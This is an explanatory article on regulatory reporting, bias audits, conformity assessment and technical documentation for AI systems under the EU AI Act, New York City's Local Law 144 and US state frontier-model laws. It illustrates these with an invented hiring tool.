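# Reporting and auditing AI systems for regulatory compliance: what must be shown, who checks it, and whether it works

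## What reports, audits and certificates are, and which laws require them

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion supported by evidence. Accountants have audited company books since the nineteenth century, and engineers have inspected boilers for about as long. Laws in New York City, the European Union, several US states and parts of Asia now extend the practice to AI. They require companies to document their systems, publish reports about them and, in some cases, let an outsider check the work. The outsider provides assurance, which is the degree of confidence that a reviewer's conclusion gives to people who cannot check for themselves, such as a job applicant or a regulator with a small staff.

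### The four parts of an audit

Every audit has a claim, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and claims that the software treats women and men alike. Checking that claim requires a criterion, such as the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Since 1978, US agencies have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in employment cases. The evidence is the record of who applied and whom the software shortlisted. If it shortlisted 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 800 women, the rates are 40% and 30%. The ratio is 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the auditor concludes that the claim fails.

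Each part can go wrong on its own. If the threshold is lowered to 0.7, the same records support the opposite conclusion. If the records come from a client that hires only nurses, the result may not hold for engineers. An audit report that omits its criteria is nearly useless to an outside reader, even if the testing was careful.

Audit criteria usually come from a law or a technical standard. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813, a bill on AI assessors, allowed for both. A "covered audit" could be either a check that a system complies with state law or an assessment under "an advanced safety standard". A system may satisfy every applicable statute and still fail to meet a demanding standard.

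### Reports, evaluations, audits, certificates and inspections

People use the words "report", "audit" and "certificate" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems under one heading, which is reasonable for a survey of bills. The differences matter, though, to someone deciding how far to trust a document.

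A report is a company's own account of its system. It may be candid and detailed, but nobody outside the company has to check it. An evaluation measures something about the system, such as how often software that ranks applicants puts a qualified one in the top ten. Judging whether the result is good enough requires a criterion. In an audit, a named reviewer applies such a criterion and commits to a conclusion.

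A certificate is a written statement by an outside body that a product, system or organisation meets a named standard. It is normally based on an audit but is much shorter, so it circulates more widely, and a buyer will often see the certificate but never the audit's findings. It covers only what the standard covers. If the standard concerns how a company manages its AI work, the certificate is evidence about the company's procedures, not about whether a particular product ranks applicants accurately.

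Official inspection differs from all of these in its legal force. A public authority can demand documents that the company would prefer to withhold, fine the company, or order it to stop. An auditor the company hires gets only the access that a contract or statute provides.

It also matters who does the checking. In first-party review, an organisation examines its own work, using either the engineers who built the system or an internal audit team that reports to the board. In second-party review, a customer or other business partner examines a supplier. In third-party review, the examiner has no stake in the product. The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and draw on a wider range of expertise than internal review. That is plausible, but the company under review usually chooses and pays the third party, so independence is a matter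 of degree.

### One hiring tool in Milan and New York

The rest of this discussion uses one invented example. A European vendor sells a tool that reads job applications, scores each one and ranks the applicants. An employer with offices in Milan and New York City buys it, and recruiters in both offices interview people from the top of the list. Under the EU's AI Act, the vendor is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system in its work.

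New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool that substantially assists hiring decisions unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses such a tool. An auditor does not count as independent if they helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. The city prescribes the calculation, which is based on impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit found an impact ratio of 0.75 would have to publish the figure, but Local Law 144 would not by itself require the employer to stop using the tool.

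In Milan, the same tool falls into the EU AI Act's "high-risk" class, which covers uses that require documentation, testing and oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The vendor will carry out its own conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements, and no outsider has to examine the tool before it is sold.

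New York requires an independent audit, but that does not make it stricter than the EU, because the audit addresses one narrow question using one kind of data. The EU assessment does not require the same independence, but it covers risk management, data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and an authority can later demand the file. A tool could therefore pass in one place and fail in the other without either reviewer having made an error.

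### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Milan office does not yet have to meet any of the high-risk duties. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool from 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law published on 24 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, the law moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

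The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the reasons. The technical standards that were to show providers how to comply were late, as were the national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment. This made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. In terms of the four parts of an audit, the EU had required companies to reach a conclusion before anyone had finished writing the criteria or member states had set up the bodies to oversee the process.

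Much of the Act's timetable did not change. According to Cooley, developers of general-purpose models, the broad models that other products run on, have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the start date for the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, remained 2 August 2026.

The treatment of existing products may matter more than the new date. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone high-risk system that a provider puts on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that sells its ranking tool in 2026 and doesn't change the design could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long, so the exemption will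 probably cover fewer systems over time. How fast that happens depends on which updates regulators consider substantial.

### The main laws and their dates

The US state laws in the table mostly cover frontier developers rather than companies like the hiring vendor. Frontier developers train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as those that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The hiring vendor is far below that threshold, but if it builds its tool on a frontier model, these laws govern its supplier.

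| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers and deployers in hiring, credit, education and similar uses | Documentation, risk management, conformity assessment (by the provider itself in most cases) | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI embedded in products | Makers of products such as medical devices and toys | The same, alongside existing product-safety checks | 2 August 2028 |
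| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Published safety framework (large developers), transparency reports, incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York State RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
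| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure statement filed with the state; later a published framework and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027 (statement); 1 January 2028 (framework and audit) |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Steps to select and regulate independent verification organisations | By 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration; no covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 |
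| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of "high-impact" AI, hiring included | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 22 January 2026 |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Conformity assessment before deployment and after significant changes | 1 March 2026 |

California began with SB 53, which relies on the developer's own account. The Governor of California (2025) said the law creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as enacted together with a second statute on transparency and safety requirements for model developers. Cooley compares California, New York and Illinois and finds that only Illinois makes frontier developers submit their compliance programmes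 to an independent audit. The firm reads this as a move from asking companies how they manage risk to asking them to prove that their processes work.

Among laws on frontier developers in the United States, only the Illinois statute requires a third-party audit. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only AI law in the country with such a requirement, but that overlooks New York City, where employers had been commissioning outside audits for three years.

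California's two newest laws regulate those who check AI systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. It directs a state agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organisations, which are outside assessors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The law places duties on the agency and the assessors but does not require developers to hire an assessor. AB 1405, which became law the same day, creates a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that from 2029 only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in the state. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has so far only told officials to study the idea of verification organisations.

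Colorado legislators passed a broad law on high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, in 2024. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, with its content still in dispute. Employers with applicants in Colorado should use the current statute rather than summaries of the 2024 text.

The Asian laws differ considerably. South Korea encourages operators of high-impact systems to seek outside certification but doesn't require it, and its government promised to delay fines for at least the first year. Vietnam's law looks stricter on paper. Cooley describes high-risk systems there as subject to conformity assessment, audits and independent testing. China has no single AI statute, but its rules come closest of all these regimes to requiring the state's permission in advance. Since 2022 it has required companies to file certain recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace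 Administration, and since August 2023 it has also required providers of public generative AI services that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

Valid federal law can override US state law, which lawyers call preemption. As of the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws in general. In the summer of 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove such a provision from the budget bill. A second attempt failed that December when House leaders left it out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

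President Trump then issued an executive order a few weeks before several state laws took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Schmidt's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can still threaten one, more slowly, by directing federal lawyers to challenge it in court.

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is slightly too broad, because a federal agency can override state law where Congress has given it that power. Whether Congress has done so for AI is still disputed.

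Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a national framework for advanced AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Illinois's statute already lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law instead, provided that the federal law also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

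### Why lawmakers chose reporting and auditing, and two objections

Governments could license AI models, as they license doctors and approve new drugs before sale, or write detailed rules for how to build them. Both approaches require the state to know in advance what a safe AI system looks like, and it mostly does not. The Center for Democracy and Technology observes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are notoriously hard to construct, and that experts agree on little about which risks matter most or how they would arise. The EU has struggled to write detailed rules, and the technical standards for its AI Act were still not ready nearly two years after the Act entered into force. Reporting and auditing require less knowledge from the regulator, because the company, which knows its system best, describes what it did and someone else checks the description.

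Lawmakers may revisit this choice. The Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, which is close to licensing them. According to DLA Piper, a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act" would have the federal government license auditors but not models.

Critics of disclosure doubt that publishing a document changes what a company does. A published report has an effect only if somebody reads it, understands it and can act on it. A job applicant in New York who finds a poor impact ratio on an employer's website can complain or apply elsewhere, but may not be in a position to do either. The law may also require little information. In Illinois, the basic transparency report covers details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but no safety results. Only large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, and they may redact trade secrets.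 The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company over the $500 million revenue threshold. Disclosure can still be useful, because journalists, competitors and prosecutors read reports too, but its effect needs to be measured.

Audits may lend credibility to AI systems that do not deserve it. This has happened with medical devices. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French breast-implant maker PIP for years while the company filled its implants with industrial silicone. Public inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The certifier had looked at procedures and paperwork, but patients and surgeons had taken its approval as a judgment on the implants themselves.

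California came close to writing that kind of credit into law. An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed the presumption before the bill passed.

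## Deciding who must check the system

For most high-risk AI systems sold in the EU, including the hiring tool, the company that built the system also checks it. Outside assessors check certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and some systems that recognise or classify people by their faces, voices or other bodily traits. Readers can follow the decision article by article in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act.

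### Who answers for what

The AI Act puts the heaviest duties on the provider, whereas New York's Local Law 144 puts them on the employer, who may never have seen the system's code. The table shows how the AI Act divides these duties.

| Who | Must do | May rely on | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (the hiring vendor) | Meet the Act's requirements, run a quality management system, complete the conformity assessment, monitor the tool after sale | Harmonised standards, once the EU has cited them; information that suppliers owe under a written agreement | The system's compliance, even where an outside body certified it; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
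| Deployer (the employer) | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, check the input data it controls, keep logs for at least six months, inform staff and applicants | The provider's instructions and declaration; it need not repeat the assessment | Its own use of the tool, with the same maximum fine |
| Internal reviewers | Carry out the provider's self-assessment | Test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed | Nothing separately under the Act; the provider answers for their mistakes |
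| Notified body | Examine the provider's procedures and technical file, run tests if the provider's are inadequate, audit periodically | The provider's documents and data | Its own competence and independence, with the same maximum fine |
| Market surveillance authority | Check systems on the market and act against those that break the rules | The provider's file, data and logs | The legality of its decisions, which companies can challenge in court |

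Internal reviewers have the weakest position of the five. The provider must write down who is responsible for what, but the Act does not require those who run the self-assessment to be independent of those who built the system.

A company can become a provider without intending to. If the Milan employer puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it, the employer takes over the provider's duties. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs can also become the provider, because it turns the chatbot into a high-risk system. The original provider must normally give the new one documentation, information about known failure modes, and technical access. It doesn't have to if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so an employer should read the chatbot's terms first.

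If the vendor builds on another company's model, the two must agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will provide. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching this duty.

### Is the system high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which describes the hiring tool.

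A provider can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without influencing them, or only prepares for an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The hiring tool can't, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Scoring applicants is profiling, which EU data protection law defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including performance at work.

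A provider that claims the exemption must record its reasoning before sale and enter the system in a public EU database. The amendments published by the European Union removed the summary of the provider's grounds from that entry, so a rejected applicant or a journalist can no longer read those grounds. The entry must still name the condition the provider relies on, and authorities can ask for the full reasoning.

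### Does the product have its own procedure?

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The provider then follows that law's assessment procedure, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it.

Software that reads chest scans and flags suspected tumours is high-risk under the AI Act because EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess nearly all software that informs a diagnosis. The notified body examines it as both a device and an AI system, using a single technical file. Bodies that already assess devices may take on the AI requirements if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products take effect. Device software in the lowest risk class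 does not become high-risk this way, because its makers assess it themselves.

The 2026 amendments narrowed this branch. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Industrial machinery has joined cars and aircraft on the list of sectors where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027 it must also specify where other product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that duplicate duties can be removed. Orrick gives that deadline as 2028, but the published regulation has 2027.

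Even in regulated products, using AI does not automatically require an outside assessor. Toy makers, for instance, may assess their own toys if they have followed harmonised standards covering all the safety requirements. A maker that builds high-risk AI into a toy keeps this option only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI Act's requirements, or "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt where standards are missing.

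### Is the system biometric?

The biometric heading in Annex III covers emotion recognition, software that sorts people by sensitive traits, and remote identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. It excludes verification, so a door that opens when an employee's face matches the photograph on file is not a high-risk system under this heading.

A provider might offer a system that searches a stadium crowd for banned spectators, in a country whose law permits it. Under Article 43(1), the provider may choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body (an outside assessor) only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it must use a notified body. The standards are late. If neither they nor common specifications are available when the rules take effect, every provider of such a system will need a notified body.

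The notified body follows Annex VII:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not made the same application elsewhere.
2. The body checks the quality management system, meaning the provider's written procedures for design, testing, data handling and monitoring.
3. It examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them.
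4. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It may inspect the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed.
5. It issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for an Annex III system, or refuses and gives detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.
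6. It audits the provider periodically and reviews planned changes to the system.

Notified bodies must also tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

If the provider sells the stadium system to the police instead, and the sale requires an Annex VII assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For police biometrics, this authority is the data protection authority or another body with the same guarantees of independence. The provider no longer chooses its assessor, but the authority may later have to investigate a system it approved.

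### Otherwise, the provider assesses itself

Everything else in Annex III, including the hiring tool, goes through the much shorter procedure in Annex VI. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation and judges whether the tool complies with the rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Finally, it verifies that how it designed the tool and how it will monitor it after sale match the documentation. This check would catch documentation that describes bias tests on a model the engineers have since replaced.

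Unlike the stadium system's provider, the vendor may assess itself even if no harmonised standards exist. If none exist, it must describe in its file how it met the requirements.

Article 43(2) of the AI Act prescribes self-assessment for every Annex III area except biometrics, so press accounts are wrong when they state, as they sometimes do, that every high-risk system needs an outside assessor. A recital in the European Union's amending regulation confirms that only biometric systems on that list currently involve notified bodies. The new Annex XIV, which lists the types of system for which a notified body can seek designation, has codes for products and for biometrics but none for hiring, credit or education. A vendor therefore cannot have a notified body's certificate under the AI Act for its hiring tool, even if it advertises one.

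Short legal summaries can add to the confusion. Orrick writes that the AI Office will be responsible for the conformity assessments of providers under its supervision, "subject to specific exceptions". Under Article 75, the AI Office is responsible only for assessing high-risk systems that need third-party assessment anyway. If a large developer built a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the developer would still assess it.

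### The declaration, the CE marking and the register

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, names any notified body that took part and states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. Since the hiring tool processes personal data, the vendor must also declare that the tool complies with EU data protection law. The vendor keeps the declaration for ten years and gives authorities a copy on request.

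The provider then adds the CE marking, the letters that manufacturers put on toys and electrical goods. For software the marking can be digital, as long as users can easily reach it from the interface or through a machine-readable code. If a notified body assessed the system, its identification number follows the letters. On a hiring tool, the letters without a number mean that the vendor assessed the tool itself, which a buyer could easily miss.

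Providers of Annex III systems must also register them before sale. The public entry includes the intended purpose, a short description of the data and logic, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration, but not the technical file. Public authorities that use such systems must register their use as well, but private employers do not have to.

| | Hiring tool | Stadium face recognition | Scan-reading software |
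|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses it | The provider | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied standards or common specifications | The notified body that assesses it as a medical device |
| Number after the CE letters | No | Yes, if a notified body took part | Yes |
| Entry in the EU's AI database | Yes, public | Yes, public (restricted for police use) | Not required |
| Rules apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

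### Changes that reopen the assessment

A substantial modification is a change made after the system goes on sale that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose, and that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. It requires a new conformity assessment, even if the modified system stays with its current user.

The hiring tool can keep learning from new applications without a new assessment if the vendor's original documentation described these updates and how the vendor would keep the tool compliant. Replacing the underlying language model with another supplier's would probably require a new assessment, unless the vendor planned for the change or can show that the tool still meets the requirements as before. Selling the tool as a way to choose whom to promote would alter its intended purpose. A sales brochure could be enough to do this, because the Act defines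 intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional material.

When a notified body has certified a system, that body decides whether a change needs a new assessment or just a supplement to the certificate. The hiring tool's vendor decides for itself whether a change needs a new assessment. It has a reason to call a change minor, and a broadly worded plan in the original file makes that easier. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on this question, which will matter more for self-assessed systems than for certified ones.

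The same judgment determines when a tool already on sale in December 2027 loses its exemption from the high-risk rules. The transitional provision refers to "significant changes in their designs", which a recital of the original 2024 Act treats as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. Under the amending regulation, what counts is the date the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, so the vendor can keep selling an unchanged tool after the deadline, even to new customers.

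### Should providers check their own systems?

Supporters of self-assessment argue that outside assessment adds a fee and a delay, which are hardest on small vendors. They are right, but this argument has limited force because providers must pay for the quality management system, testing and documentation even when they assess themselves.

The shortage of assessors is a better argument. The European Commission cited delays in designating them when it proposed the 2026 amendments. If every hiring, credit and education tool needed a certificate, the few available bodies would have to either let long queues form or rush approvals. But this is a reason to delay the requirement, and it is partly circular, because few firms will train specialists to assess hiring tools under the AI Act while notified bodies cannot be designated to assess those tools.

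Providers also know their systems better than an outside assessor could. The vendor's engineers know which applications went into the training data and where the rankings go wrong. Annex VII partly makes up for this by giving the assessor access to the documents, the data and, if necessary, the model. But the engineers could also use their knowledge of the tool's weaknesses to leave out the tests that would reveal them.

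The main objection to self-assessment is the conflict of interest, since the vendor cannot lawfully sell a new tool until its own assessment comes out positive. To prevent this kind of conflict in notified bodies, the Act bars them from helping to design or market high-risk systems and from doing consultancy work that compromises their judgment. It requires no comparable separation inside a company that assesses itself.

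Defenders reply that the provider signs a declaration, and that an authority can later inspect the file and impose a fine. How much this deters vendors depends on how often authorities inspect. Small companies face the lower of the two fine limits, so a vendor with 100 staff and €20 million in turnover could be fined at most 3% of turnover, or €600,000. If authorities inspected one vendor in a hundred each year and always imposed the maximum fine, the expected fine would be €6,000 a year, which is probably less than a thorough assessment costs. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies, cutting the maximum for a firm with €150 million in turnover from €15 million to €4.5 million. The fine understates what a vendor has to lose, because it also risks losing the right to sell its product, and customers may sue.

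Another reply is that outsiders paid by the provider also have conflicts of interest and can miss fraud, as in the breast-implant scandal. That is a good reason not to expect much from certificates, but it does not show that a company's own check is as good. A notified body has other clients and a designation to protect, and it can run its own tests.

On balance, the objection is stronger for hiring tools than for most products. Self-assessment relies on later inspection to keep the assessors honest. But rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, and one person's rejection reveals little about how the tool treats a group, so inspections that depend on complaints will miss much of the harm.

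The Commission can change the arrangement without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it move hiring and the other Annex III uses to all or part of the Annex VII procedure, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It has no record of self-assessment to consider yet, because the duty to assess these systems does not begin until December 2027. After that, authorities could draw a random sample of self-assessed systems from the EU database and re-examine their files, though the Act does not require this.

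## Writing the technical file and the public report

When a vendor assesses its own tool, the technical file is most of the evidence an inspector will later have. Regulators must keep the trade secrets in it confidential, but competitors would not, so customers and the public get shorter documents. Recruiters and job applicants also have little use for a long account of training data.

| Reader | Hiring tool (EU) | General-purpose model (EU) | Frontier model (California, New York, Illinois) |
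|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The full technical file, on request | Technical documentation, on request; also a safety report on the most advanced models, if the developer has signed the EU's code of practice | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use, normally every three months (large developers only) |
| Customer | Instructions for use | Documentation for companies that build on the model | No separate document |
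| Public | An entry in the EU's database | A summary of the training content | A transparency report |

### What the technical file must contain

The vendor must complete the file before selling the tool. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page reproduces the AI Act's list of minimum contents, which fall into nine groups.

| Part of the file | What the vendor must record | Example for the hiring tool |
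|---|---|---|
| General description | Purpose, version and its relation to earlier versions, connected software, user interface | Ranks applications for office jobs; version 3.2 replaces 3.1 |
| Development | Design choices, bought-in models, training data and its origin, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | Which past applications went into training, and who labelled them |
| Functioning and control | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight | Lower accuracy for CVs with career gaps |
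| Metrics | Why the chosen measures suit the system | Why the vendor counts qualified applicants in the top ten |
| Risk management | The process for finding and reducing risks | Recruiters who never look past the first page of results |
| Changes | What the vendor has altered over the system's life | A new language model in version 3.0 |
| Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or how the vendor met the requirements without them | Other technical standards the vendor used |
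| Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The signed declaration for the tool |
| Monitoring after sale | The plan for checking performance in use | A quarterly comparison of shortlists by sex |

The part on development is the longest and probably the hardest to write honestly. It must explain what the system is designed to optimise for. Suppose the vendor trained its tool on old applications, each labelled with whether the employer hired the person. The tool then favours applicants who resemble the people earlier recruiters chose, and these may not be the ones who would do the job well. An engineer who has to write this down may see the problem, and an inspector who reads it can ask what the vendor did about it. The vendor must also explain any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, such as removing postcodes that improved accuracy but could indicate ethnicity.

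The file must describe the training data in general terms, but it need not include the data, the source code or the trained model. An inspector who wants to repeat a test will have to ask for more. Annex IV also sets no pass marks, so although the vendor must report how accurate the tool is for particular groups, no figure is automatically too low. The vendor only has to supply items "as applicable", so a missing item could be either irrelevant or forgotten. A careful vendor marks irrelevant items "not applicable" and gives a reason.

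Small and medium-sized firms, and those one size up, can supply the same elements "in a simplified manner", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a nonprofit's copy of the amending law. They must use a form that the Commission has to draw up. Notified bodies must accept this form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. But no notified body will read the hiring vendor's file, so if the simplified version is too thin, an inspector may be the first outsider to find out.

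### Turning "tested for bias" into a record

Many product documents contain claims like "the system was tested for bias". Nobody can check such a claim, because it doesn't identify the system version, the people, the measure or the result. Annex IV requires the technical file to include the test procedure, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics used for potentially discriminatory impacts, the test logs, and reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

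The entry below uses the invented figures from the earlier example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, build of 6 September 2027 |
| Dataset | 1,800 applications for office jobs in Milan, January to June 2027, from two clients; no overlap with the training data |
| Groups | 1,000 men and 800 women, as applicants described themselves |
| Metric and criterion | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's; at least 0.8, a threshold the vendor fixed on 1 September |
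| Result | 240 of 800 women (30%) and 400 of 1,000 men (40%); ratio 0.75, below the criterion |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval: 0.66 to 0.85 |
| Known gaps | No data on ethnicity, age or disability; no nursing or warehouse jobs; excludes 64 applicants who did not state their sex |
| Decision | Stop the release, retrain, and repeat the test on new applications |
| Signature | Name of the head of testing, 20 September 2027 |

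The date of the criterion matters because a vendor that picks its threshold after seeing the result can always pass.

Annex IV doesn't mention statistical uncertainty, but the result is hard to interpret without it. The interval is calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true ratio. Here it includes 0.8, so the test suggests a problem but can't rule out that the true ratio meets the criterion. With ten times as many applicants and the same shortlisting rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.72 and 0.78, entirely below 0.8, leaving little doubt that the true ratio falls short.

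The vendor also needs to defend its choice of metric, because a ratio of shortlisting rates doesn't show whether the men and women were equally qualified. It could add a second entry based on the judgment of experienced recruiters, who would mark the qualified applicants without seeing the tool's scores. The vendor would then compare the share of qualified women and of qualified men who reached the shortlist. If the gap disappears, differences in who applied may explain it. But if the recruiters have the same biases as the tool, this comparison won't reveal them.

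Filling the gap on ethnicity would be harder because EU data protection law treats ethnicity as a special category of data. Under the 2026 amendments, the vendor may use such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It may not let other parties access the data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. After that, only the signed record, the counts and the test logs will remain, so the vendor should write them for a reader who cannot repeat the test on the original data.

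### Logs and instructions for the employer

The technical file describes how the tool works in general. To find out what the tool did with a particular application, an investigator needs the logs, which the software records automatically. *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale. The Act prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it. The hiring vendor therefore has to choose its own fields, and a useful log would contain at least the tool's version, the time, the vacancy, the application's reference number, and the score and rank.

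Even that may miss the most important part of the decision, which is what the people involved did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles or to oversight that nobody exercised. In Milan, the log might show that the tool ranked an applicant 48th and that a recruiter rejected her, but not whether the recruiter opened her application. The paper concludes that such logs fall short of what the Act requires, which is debatable because Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". But an employer that says humans make its hiring decisions will struggle to prove it without a record of what those humans did. Keeping such a record also means monitoring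 the recruiters, which is a drawback.

The vendor must keep the technical file for ten years after the tool goes on sale, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*. But it has to keep logs for only six months, the same minimum as the employer, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. If the tool rejects someone in January and she complains in September, the file will still describe the tool, but both companies may already have deleted the record of what it did with her application. Six months is only a minimum because the period must suit the system's purpose, and disputes over hiring often take longer than that to arise. However, data protection law discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The vendor and the employer should agree on a period and write down why they chose it.

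The employer receives instructions for use, not the technical file. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to be concise and complete, two aims that conflict. They must state the tool's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, the oversight measures, the required maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The vendor can leave out its design trade-offs, its test logs and most of what it knows about the training data.

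The list also includes performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate", and it is hard to see when it would not be appropriate for a hiring tool. The Milan recruiters need to know that the ranking is less reliable for people with career gaps, because they are the ones who could correct for it. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the employer to use the instructions in any required data protection impact assessment, so anything the vendor leaves out will be missing from that assessment too.

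### What developers of general-purpose models must document

If the vendor builds its tool on a general-purpose model, another company holds part of the explanation for the tool's behaviour. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires that company to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers who publish the parameters of a free and open-source model are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that are specific to the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market or society at large.

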